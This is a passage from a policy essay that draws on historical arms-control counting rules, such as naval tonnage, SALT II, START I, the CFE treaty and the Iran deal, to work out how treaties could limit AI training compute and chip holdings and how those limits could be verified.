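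A common factor requires an estimate of how quickly algorithms improve, and published estimates differ widely. The usual figure of about 3× a year comes from a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, which used data from 2012 to 2023. Scher's draft uses this figure, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 3.9 each year.

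The later estimate by Ho and colleagues of 6× (range 1× to 50×) depends heavily on the model family. The first two generations of Meta's Llama models give 5× and 4×, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20× figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rises to 9× if they follow the most efficiently trained models instead of the most capable ones.

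MIRI, the institute behind Scher's draft, published the highest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, the post tracks the lowest training compute anyone had used to reach it, based on models from 2023 to 2025. The median trend is 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the capability levels the author trusts most is 60×. The author expects about 20× in the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

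These estimates partly measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while MIRI includes the later stages. MIRI also measures how little compute developers need to catch up with an existing model, which may be easier than reaching a new level of capability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 6× estimate, agreed in an online discussion that 3× is too low for catching up. Catching up is probably what matters for a treaty, because the fear is that someone will use a small, permitted training run to reproduce a model that once required a run large enough to be banned.

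Suppose the parties banned training above 10²⁴ effective FLOP, measured by the methods of the year they signed. The table shows the limit in ordinary FLOP two years later and how long 16 H100s would need to reach it at 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after two years | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 162 days |
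| 6× | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 41 days |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 days |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10 hours |

If the gain is 16× or more, the banned level falls below 10²² FLOP, where Scher's draft only starts to monitor training. Choosing the wrong rate would also make the limit far too loose or too strict. If the parties assumed 3× and the true gain was 20×, developers could legally train with 44 times the intended effective compute after two years. In the reverse case, the limit would be 44 times stricter than intended and would stop a lot of harmless work.

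A single factor may not suit all training runs. Ho and colleagues warn that efficiency could be improving faster for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP than for runs of 10²¹, but they don't have enough data to check. If so, a factor based on frontier models would be too strict for small ones. The yearly gain is too uncertain for a treaty to apply the factor automatically. Effective compute is still a sound concept, and analysts can use it to describe progress.

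### Methane and tank divisions

Climate agreements already use an exchange rate between greenhouse gases that has a physical basis. A ton of methane traps far more heat than a ton of carbon dioxide, but methane breaks down in the atmosphere after about 12 years on average, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The rate therefore depends on the period considered. According to the 2021 assessment by the UN's climate panel, a ton of methane counts as about 81 tons of carbon dioxide over 20 years and about 28 tons over 100 years.

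One country might emit 100 million tons of carbon dioxide and 2 million tons of methane, while another emits 180 million tons of carbon dioxide and no methane. Over 100 years, the first country's emissions are equivalent to 156 million tons of carbon dioxide, less than the second's. Over 20 years, they are equivalent to 262 million tons, more than the second's. Scientists can calculate the rate for converting methane to carbon dioxide over any time span, but they can't say which time span is right. Governments settled on 100 years for reporting under the Paris Agreement, and the system works well enough because everyone uses the same convention.

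Effective compute needs a similar convention, a test for deciding whether two models count as equally good. An index combining chips and capability scores would need much more, because the two don't contribute known amounts to a single effect, as greenhouse gases do to warming.

Military analysts had the same difficulty during the Cold War. The armies of NATO and the Warsaw Pact had different equipment, and Soviet divisions were generally smaller than American ones, so counting divisions was misleading. In the 1970s the US Army began to score each weapon against a standard weapon of its type. Analysts multiplied these scores by a weight for each category, such as tanks or artillery, and added them up. They then divided the sum by the score of an American armoured division to get an army's strength in armoured division equivalents. If a Soviet division scored 0.65, a hundred of them counted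 as 65.

This improved on counting divisions, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer used it in the 1980s to argue that NATO could prevent a quick Soviet victory. But the weights came largely from military experts' judgement, and the sum left out training, leadership, terrain and supplies. Eliot Cohen criticised such comparisons for neglecting how the Soviet Union planned to fight. Joshua Epstein objected that no static score could show how a war would develop, which depends on movement, losses and reinforcements.

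The score remained a tool for analysts. When the two alliances agreed to limit their armies in 1990, they set separate limits for tanks, artillery and other kinds of equipment.

### The naval yardstick

Major arms treaties probably came closest to a composite index in the naval talks between the world wars. The 1922 treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the American limit allowed 15 ships of the largest size and the Japanese limit nine.

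According to Braisted (1991), *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the ratio came from an American proposal to stop building at about half the level that the navy's advisers wanted, not from a formula for naval strength. Japan accepted the lower number after the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the Pacific, a part of the deal that the tonnage figures did not include.

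Even the definition of a ton caused trouble. In 1927 the British revealed that they had measured their capital ships by an older definition, and that by the treaty's definition they had about 604,000 tons. This made the ratio closer to 6:5:3.

The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the total, so navies competed to build cruisers of exactly the permitted size, as Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* describes. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 but failed to agree on a total.

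The Americans and British failed to agree largely because they wanted different ships, and each government preferred a way of counting that favoured the ships it intended to build. The Americans had few overseas bases and wanted large, long-range cruisers with 8-inch guns. The British had many bases and long trade routes to patrol, so they wanted many smaller cruisers. The American delegation proposed a single limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for all cruisers. The British asked for at least 70 ships, which an American admiral calculated would total 600,000 tons and President Hoover later put at about 450,000. The British also wanted to divide cruisers into two classes, with a strict limit on the heavy one.

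In 1929 the Americans proposed a solution that became known as the yardstick, which would convert every cruiser into "equivalent tons" according to its tonnage, age and guns. Admiral Hilary Jones, who may have originated the idea, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. The smaller gun fired faster, and he thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges. He estimated that a cruiser kept 60% of its original value at the end of its 20-year life. The General Board, senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy, estimated 50%.

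Braisted gives these values but not the full formula. If the factors were simply multiplied, a 20-year-old cruiser of 7,000 tons with 6-inch guns would count as follows:

Jones: 7,000 × 0.60 × 0.96 ≈ 4,030 equivalent tons

General Board: 7,000 × 0.50 × 0.96 = 3,360 equivalent tons

Two groups of experts in the same navy thus gave the same ship values that differed by a sixth. The General Board objected that the yardstick's values for age and guns were subjective, and it preferred plain tonnage in separate categories. The Americans also kept their values secret from the British, who had their own calculations. A yardstick whose values only one side knows is not much use as a treaty unit, although it may help that side decide what to accept.

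By September 1929 the British had come down to 50 cruisers (15 of them heavy) totalling 339,000 tons. They would allow the Americans 18 heavy cruisers, but the General Board wanted 21, and each side could claim that its numbers meant parity. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, later recalled that Jones had called the yardstick camouflage. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called this kind of parity a fiction, but thought it didn't matter as long as the countries kept the peace.

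The NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* page has the text of the treaty they signed in London in 1930. It contains no yardstick. It divides cruisers into a heavy class, with guns above 6.1 inches, and a light class, and limits each separately:

| Tons allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
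| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Both classes | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The British had the larger total, yet both governments described the result as parity. One can work out the exchange rate that this implies. The Americans had 180,000 − 146,800 = 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers, and the British had 192,200 − 143,500 = 48,700 more tons of light ones:

48,700 ÷ 33,200 ≈ 1.47 light tons per heavy ton

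Article 18 of the treaty confirms a rate of this size. It let the United States replace any of its last three heavy cruisers, each about 10,000 tons, with 15,166 tons of light cruisers, or about 1.52 light tons per heavy ton.

The negotiators apparently got this odd number by working backwards from equal totals. With 15 heavy cruisers, as many as the British had, the United States would have 150,000 tons of them. To match the British total of 339,000 tons, it would then need 189,000 tons of light cruisers, which is 45,500 more than its ordinary allowance. Dividing 45,500 by the three heavy cruisers it had given up gives 15,167. Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, gave the American total as 339,000 tons if the United States built the same types as Britain and about 323,000 if it built more heavy ships.

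The rate of 1.5 tons of light cruiser per ton of heavy cruiser was one at which Britain and the United States could both sign, and it had little to do with the guns. By Jones's values, a ton of heavy cruiser was worth only 1 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.04 tons of light cruiser of the same age. The American delegation's draft gave up three of the heavy cruisers that the General Board wanted and added 35,000 tons of new light ones, or about 1.17 light tons per heavy ton.

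It also applied to only one exchange, which the United States could make for three ships. Britain and Japan had no similar option. In letters after the signing, the three governments agreed that they could replace an old cruiser only with one of the same class. The treaty did let them transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, ton for ton, but only up to a tenth of the receiving class's tonnage. A few years earlier, they had firmly rejected France's plan to give each navy one tonnage total for all its ships and let it build whatever it liked.

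Counting cruisers in separate classes was still imperfect. A light cruiser could be as large as a heavy one, as Naval Gazing (2019) points out, and the United States built some that were. Japan resented its lower limits, and the system collapsed within a few years. But the treaty settled the cruiser dispute between Britain and the United States, which a single tonnage limit and the yardstick had both failed to do.

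A similar bargain may be possible for AI. One government might accept a lower limit on its largest cluster in return for more chips overall, at whatever rate the two sides agreed on. They would not have to claim that this rate measured the true value of a chip in a large cluster relative to chips elsewhere, or find a formula that would also suit every country that joined later.

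## Writing separate limits with rules from arms control

If the parties can't agree on one formula for everything, they can write several limits, each with its own counting rule. Past negotiators did this for missiles, tanks and uranium. They often had to count things they couldn't see, or that an owner could quickly convert to another use, and both problems arise with AI chips.

We can compare the rules by applying them to States A and B again. Each state owns one million H100-equivalents, but A has 800,000 of them in one cluster, while B has 10,000 at each of 100 sites. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or more. The table shows how long each state would need to break the ban if its chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

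| Chips used | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| A's large cluster | 37 days |
| One of B's sites | 8 years |
| All of B's sites, losing a fifth of their speed to slow connections | 37 days |
| All of B's sites, losing half of their speed | 59 days |

### Counting every item by its type

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited missiles that carry several warheads for different targets. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but not the warheads. The treaty therefore counted by type (NTI, *SALT II Text*, 1979). Once a party had tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, and every launcher of the type built for it counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. Each side could have up to 1,200 such launchers, with no more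 than 820 of them on land.

The rule overcounted on purpose. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, launchers for single-warhead missiles looked like those for multiple-warhead missiles, so the parties put all of them in the stricter category. Applying the same approach to warheads, by counting each missile at the highest number it had been tested with, would have overstated the total much more. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, so 100 missiles with at most 300 warheads would have counted as 700.

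SALT II never formally took effect. President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and the Senate never voted. But START I used a similar rule for new missiles, which counted as carrying the largest number of warheads their owner had tested them with.

For AI, a type rule would count each chip at the highest speed that anyone had demonstrated for its type, whatever settings its owner used. An inspector would only have to identify the chip. The rule would matter most for chips that a manufacturer has slowed down. One million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s by TPP. If their owners could use new software to make them as fast as H200s, the type rule would count them as one million H100s.

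If the reduction is permanent, the H20 should be a separate type. SALT II had a comparable exception for 31 Soviet bombers used as tankers. They did not count as bombers, but the Soviet Union had to give them visible features showing that they could no longer serve as bombers. A slowed chip would need equivalent proof, which would be harder to provide because the relevant circuits are microscopic.

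The parties would also have to decide what makes a chip a new type. Under SALT II, a land-based missile was new if, for example, its length, diameter or launch weight differed from those of earlier missiles by more than 5%. A similar test for a chip's TPP, memory and bandwidth would make the H200 a new type, because it has 76% more memory than the H100. The parties would then have to give it its own value.

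START I also guarded against a government testing a large new missile with one warhead to get a low count, then adding more warheads later. It set a minimum count based on the missile's throw-weight, which is roughly the load it can carry to its target. The minimum was 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,100 kg and a 100 kg warhead would count as carrying at least eight. The parties to an AI treaty could set a similar minimum based on the area of a chip's silicon, in case a manufacturer sold a large chip with half its circuits switched off.

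If A and B owned the same chips, a type rule wouldn't change their totals. But it would make slowed chips unattractive to any country near its ceiling, since a slowed chip would count as much toward the ceiling as a fast one.

### Ceilings inside ceilings

START I had several ceilings at once, and a party had to stay within all of them. The treaty articles in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* give these limits for each side:

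| Item | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Heavy land-based missiles within that total | 154 |
| Warheads | 6,000 |
| Warheads on missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads on heavy land-based missiles | 1,540 |
| Warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 |
| Total throw-weight of missiles | 3,600 metric tons |

The smaller ceilings pushed both sides towards weapons the negotiators considered less dangerous. Missiles could carry only 4,900 of the 6,000 warheads, so a party that wanted the full number had to assign at least 1,100 to bombers, which take hours to reach their targets. The throw-weight ceiling stopped a party from replacing all its small missiles with large ones.

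These limits were the same for both countries but required different cuts, because only the Soviet Union had the kind of heavy missiles covered by the ceiling of 154. According to a treaty summary on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet Union promised in a separate letter to scrap 22 of its SS-18 launchers a year for seven years.

For AI, the parties could set a ceiling on the national total and a sub-limit on the largest cluster. Suppose each state may own one million H100-equivalents but put no more than 100,000 in one cluster. B already complies. A has to split its large cluster into at least eight, each of which would need 293 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A would probably ask for something in return, perhaps a limit on something B has more of.

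A would have to separate the clusters physically, because if it only unplugged the cables between eight halls on the same campus, it could plug them in again and finish the banned run in 37 days. Even if the clusters were far apart, A might train one model across all eight. If that halved their speed, the run would take 73 days.

START I also counted new missile silos before they were finished. A silo began to count when the builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after they began to dig, whichever came first. Similarly, a large new data centre could begin to count at its planned size towards the cluster limit a year after construction began. That would give the other side some warning before the chips arrived. The national total should still exclude planned chips.

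### A fixed number for what inspectors can't see

Bombers were difficult to count because crews could change their loads between flights. START I counted each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as carrying ten warheads, and each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers as carrying eight. Each additional bomber counted as carrying the maximum number of cruise missiles its type was equipped for, which was higher. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes such counting rules to technical difficulties with verification.

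The numbers also look like the result of a bargain, because they gave the two sides similar totals (150 × 10 = 1,500 and 180 × 8 = 1,440). They bore little relation to the largest possible load. Under SALT II, the parties had agreed to equip their existing types of heavy bomber for no more than 20 such missiles. At that maximum, 150 American bombers would have carried 3,000 warheads but counted as 1,500. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one warhead, so a hundred such planes with 16 bombs each would have carried 1,600 weapons but counted as 100.

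Governments would probably want to keep inspectors out of some military and intelligence data centres. An AI treaty could allow this and count each closed site as a fixed amount of compute, but using the same amount for every site would be a mistake. If each closed site counted as 50,000 H100-equivalents, country A could lower its total from one million to 250,000 by closing its large cluster to inspectors. Country B's total would rise to five million if it closed all its sites.

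The charge therefore has to depend on the size of the site, which outsiders can estimate from its electrical power. A charge of 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt would be 50% more than a site full of H100s would hold. At that rate, A's total would be 1.4 million if it closed its large cluster, while closing one of B's sites would add only 5,000 to B's total.

The extra charge is necessary because each owner can choose which sites to close. Owners with old, slow chips would rather let inspectors count them, while those with the newest chips would rather accept the charge. The rate should therefore match the most efficient chips in use. A B300 counts as 3.79 H100s by its 4-bit TPP and draws about twice as much power as an H100, so the rate for a site full of B300s would be about 1,900 H100s per megawatt. The parties would have to raise the rate as chips improved, or closed sites could hold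 more compute than the charge covered.

### A low number for less worrying items

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties counted the warheads actually installed on missiles, but for bombers they used an attribution rule that counted each one as a single warhead, whatever it could carry.

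Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so a count of the actual load would have been zero. Counting each bomber as one warhead was a convenient compromise that required no inspection of what the bombers might carry in a war. Bombers are also slower than missiles and their crews can turn back, so negotiators worried less about a surprise attack by bombers. But the rule could greatly undercount what the bombers could carry. Sixty bombers that could each carry 20 cruise missiles counted as 60 warheads, although they could deliver 1,200.

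Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives an expert estimate of about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads on each side, above the treaty's limit of 1,550. The bomber rule probably explains part of the difference, because independent analysts often count the weapons stored at bomber bases.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The November meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders produced no concrete agreement to replace the treaty, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

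An AI treaty could use a similar discount for sites that only run finished models. Suppose chips at verified inference sites count as a quarter of their normal value. State A trains models on its large cluster and serves users with its other 200,000 chips, while State B uses 40 of its sites for training and 60 for inference:

State A: 800,000 + 200,000 × 0.25 = 850,000

State B: 400,000 + 600,000 × 0.25 = 550,000

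If the ceiling were one million, B could add another 1.8 million H100-equivalents at inference sites, for a physical total of 2.8 million. If B then broke the agreement and trained one model on all of them at half speed, the discount meant to spare harmless uses would have shortened the banned run from 59 days to 21.

START I had two rules that could limit this damage. A party could lower the number of warheads assigned to its existing missile types, but only by 1,250 in total, about a fifth of the overall ceiling. If it lowered the number for a missile by more than two, it also had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one.

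The AI treaty could cap the discount at a fifth of each state's ceiling, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, so B could own at most 1.2 million in total. The treaty could also require a physical change to the inference sites, such as removing the fast connections between groups of 24 chips. Each group could still serve users, because 24 chips can hold a copy of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits, but training a very large model on the whole site would be much slower. The owner could reinstall the connections, so the discount should be smaller if this would take days rather than months.

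Counting inference chips at the quarter rate makes sense only for a limit on training. If the parties also worry about how many copies of a model each country can run, these chips should count in full.

### Five classes of equipment and several zones

In November 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and set the same five ceilings for each alliance:

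| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

An alliance could choose how to divide its tanks among its members, although no country could have more than 13,300. It could not trade unused tank allowance for extra artillery. This avoided the need for an exchange rate, but each alliance had to stay within the limit for each class of equipment, even if its generals valued the classes quite differently.

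The purpose was to prevent a surprise attack, so the location of equipment mattered as well as the quantity. In the central zone, which included Germany and Poland, each alliance could have only 7,500 tanks in active units. Other limits covered the northern and southern flanks, so that an army leaving the centre could not gather there.

The zone boundaries caused problems. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits did not apply. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia wanted more forces in the North Caucasus than the flank limits allowed, and the parties had to revise those limits in 1996. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) already described the treaty as abandoned.

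An AI treaty with separate classes could limit each state to 600,000 H100-equivalents for training and 600,000 for inference. States A and B are both well below the combined ceiling of 1.2 million, but A has 800,000 for training, which is 200,000 too many. A could scrap the excess chips or convert them to inference. Converting them would leave it with 600,000 for training and 400,000 for inference. B already complies. If the treaty let states move unused allowance from one class to the other, A would not have to do anything.

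Zones could prevent A from splitting its large cluster only on paper. If no region could contain more than 100,000 training chips, A would have to move most of the cluster's chips hundreds of kilometres, and gathering them again would take time and visible construction. Zones would do less against training over slow connections, the method that would let B use all its sites together.

Chinese companies rent chips in third countries such as Malaysia. If an agreement limited only chips on Chinese and American soil, both countries' companies could put their new chips elsewhere, as the Soviet army moved its tanks beyond the Urals. The parties would need to count rented chips abroad from the start.

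### Working backwards from one year

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme. The negotiators chose several limits together so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, which would give other governments time to notice and respond. Before the deal, Western governments estimated that Iran would need two to three months.

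Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, from 0.7% to around 90% for a weapon. The deal let Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, using up to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, and keep up to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium (measured as the gas uranium hexafluoride).

A rough calculation shows why all of these limits were necessary. Analysts measure enrichment work in separative work units. Producing a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, and one of the old centrifuges performs about 0.85 units a year:

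5,060 × 0.85 ≈ 4,300 units per year

5,400 ÷ 4,300 ≈ 1.26 years, or 15 months

With the permitted stock of 300 kg, Iran would need about 950 fewer units, because that uranium is already partly enriched. This reduces the time to a little over 12 months. Before the deal, Iran had several tons of low-enriched uranium. Starting from that stock, it would have needed only about 1,500 more units, which the same 5,060 centrifuges could perform in about four months. A limit on centrifuges alone would therefore have missed the target by a wide margin. The enrichment limit mattered because a stock of uranium at 20% would have shortened the time further.

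The one-year estimate assumed declared centrifuges of a known model. Better centrifuges or a secret plant would have shortened it. It covered only the time needed to produce the material, not the time needed to build a weapon. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors found that Iran continued to comply at first, but Iran reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified.

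For AI, the chips correspond to the centrifuges and a saved model to the stock of enriched uranium, since a developer can continue training it. The limit on each training run corresponds to the limit on enrichment, because it determines how far the saved models have already come:

time to violation = (FLOP of the banned run − FLOP already used for the saved model) ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

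Starting from nothing, a cluster that needs a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP has about 80,000 H100-equivalents:

10²⁷ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 80,000

If the party may legally have a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the work is already done, and the cluster can have only 72,000 chips. If it may have one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit falls to 40,000. Better algorithms also shorten the training time. If they become three times as efficient every year, a cluster that needs one year today would have to shrink from 80,000 chips to about 9,000 within two years for the training to still take a year.

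This works for single clusters but fails for whole countries. By rough estimates, the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies have 2.8 million. If all their chips could work together at 40% of peak speed, the Americans could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in two days and the Chinese in ten. To make that computation take a year, the parties would have to limit each country to the same 80,000 H100-equivalents, about half a percent of the American total, which no government is likely to accept.

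The year would have to come mainly from the time it takes to bring chips together. Suppose B needs 12 months to build a site for 800,000 chips and then 37 days for the training run, or about 13 months altogether. If B can instead train across its existing sites at half speed, it needs only 59 days. An AI treaty with a one-year target would therefore depend heavily on how well training works over slow connections between a hundred sites, which nobody has settled publicly.

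Iran shipped most of its uranium to Russia, where it could no longer use it, but a government can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a disk. The parties would be safer assuming that each side still has every model it has ever trained.

### Equal, proportional or converging ceilings

The counting rules leave open how high each country's ceiling should be. With the same rough national estimates, three ways of setting it give very different results (in millions of H100-equivalents):

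| Method | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 14.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 to 1 |
| Equal ceilings of 8 million | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1 to 1 |
| Proportional cuts of 44% | 8.0 | 1.6 | 5.1 to 1 |
| Converging ceilings, halfway to 8 million | 11.2 | 5.4 | 2.1 to 1 |

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. They think the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. On this view, proportional ceilings are a bad offer because they would write a temporary American lead into law.

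Other writers give reasons to think they are right about China. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) notes that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while the Americans were ahead. It adds that China seems to be catching up in models and is adding electricity generation much faster, so it would be accepting a limit just as its advantages became clearer. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

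Some Chinese participants apparently draw a similar lesson from the Cold War. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which the writer mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination and a counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one anecdote, but anyone who proposes copying Soviet-era treaties should expect the objection.

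China's nuclear policy is probably better evidence. China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and it has long insisted that the other two make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. Halving all three arsenals would leave China with about 300 warheads and the other two with about 2,500 each. Japan accepted a lower naval ratio in 1922, but it got the American promise about bases in return.

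The American case for keeping a lead is that an agreement might fail, and the United States would be safer if it were ahead when that happened, for example because China cheated or withdrew. Treasury Secretary Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for slower development, but also for tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", The Brussels Times reports. CNAS (2025) argued that selling H200 chips to China contradicted the government's goal of technological preeminence.

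Both arguments can be true, in which case China would reject the terms that would make the United States feel safe. One way out is to set different ceilings at first and bring them together over time. START I phased in its cuts, limiting each side to 9,150 warheads after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. An AI treaty could bring its ceilings together over a similar period. The American lead would then shrink only as the United States gained experience with China's compliance, and China would know when its ceiling would match the American one.

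Holdings would also remain unequal for some time under an equal ceiling. According to the highest estimate in the IAPS brief, China can make the equivalent of about 600,000 Hopper chips a year. At that rate, it would need more than eight years to go from 2.8 million to 8 million without imports, even if none of its chips wore out. A skeptical Chinese negotiator would therefore ask for an end to export controls, or at least for guaranteed chip purchases.

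An agreement could also make only the most sensitive limit equal. Both countries could have the same maximum size for a cluster and a training run, while the United States kept a larger total for its businesses. China would not be behind in training large models, though it would have fewer chips to run them. The weakness is that if training across many sites works well, the United States could leave the agreement and use its extra chips to pull ahead of China more quickly.

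Adding allies would complicate any ratio. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026, and Russia responds to American demands to include China by asking that Britain and France be included too, according to Fox News. China could make a similar argument about Japanese, British or Emirati data centres full of American chips. A ceiling for each bloc, as in the CFE treaty, might address that argument, but China has few allies with many chips to add.

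### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Missiles have few civilian uses, so destroying one does not make hospitals or shops less productive, but most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. If equal ceilings of 8 million H100-equivalents took effect today, American companies would have to give up 6.4 million, and they would certainly oppose it. Nuclear energy is a closer parallel because governments also have to monitor civilian materials that could be used for weapons. Baker expects similar difficulties for AI agreements, including the need to verify nationwide inventories of dual-use items. Unlike chips, uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track, as Baker notes.

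Software can also change what a chip does, sometimes within minutes. Arms treaties could rely on conversions taking time and leaving traces. Under START I, for example, a bomber newly equipped for nuclear cruise missiles changed category when it left the workshop. There is no comparable moment when a company switches machines from serving customers to training a model. Rules based on use, such as the inference discount, are therefore much less reliable than rules based on the type of chip, the connections or the power supply.

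Finally, chips become outdated quickly. SALT II banned the construction of additional fixed launchers for land-based missiles and let the parties enlarge existing silos by no more than 32%, which limited the size of future missiles. A data centre's operator can install chips that are twice as fast without changing the building. The power supply limits computing capacity less tightly than a silo limits missile size, since each generation of chips does more computation per megawatt.

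The short life of chips would make cuts easier, however. If each chip lasts about four years, a country can reduce its total by buying fewer replacements, without destroying working machines. The United States would probably need several years to fall from 14.4 million to 8 million this way, because most of its computing power is recent and the old, slow chips wear out first. A seven-year schedule like START I's would fit this fairly well.

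## Checking the declared totals and updating the units

Under any of these ceilings, each government would have to show how many chips its country has, and the other side would need a way to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven, including those led by Ben Harack at Oxford and by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, have a register of where the chips are. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would track chips from production.

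Together, the proposals suggest a fairly simple procedure. A government declares its chips, and inspectors compare the declaration with manufacturers' records and visit the sites. From then on, the government reports every chip that moves or breaks.

### The first declaration

The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would include chips' serial numbers, where they have them, and the connections between chips. An appendix gives a schedule by cluster size. The table compares this schedule with the time each cluster would need to break the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP if it used 8-bit numbers and ran at 50% utilisation.

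| Cluster size, H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, inspectors would register clusters of each size at about the time their owners could first break the ban, or a little earlier. This schedule doesn't quite fit the draft's articles, which allow 120 days for the whole search. According to the appendix, owners should have reported all clusters by day 100, but the authorities would keep looking for unreported small ones for up to two years. The delay affects few chips, since most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities.

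A declaration makes cheating easier to prove, although it proves nothing by itself. With a register of declared clusters, the United States would only have to show that a Chinese cluster exists and is not on the list, instead of having to show that the cluster had done forbidden training.

### Manufacturers' records

Governments can already demand sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of these records, which would reveal less about a company's customers than a full copy would.

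Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unexplained. But Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

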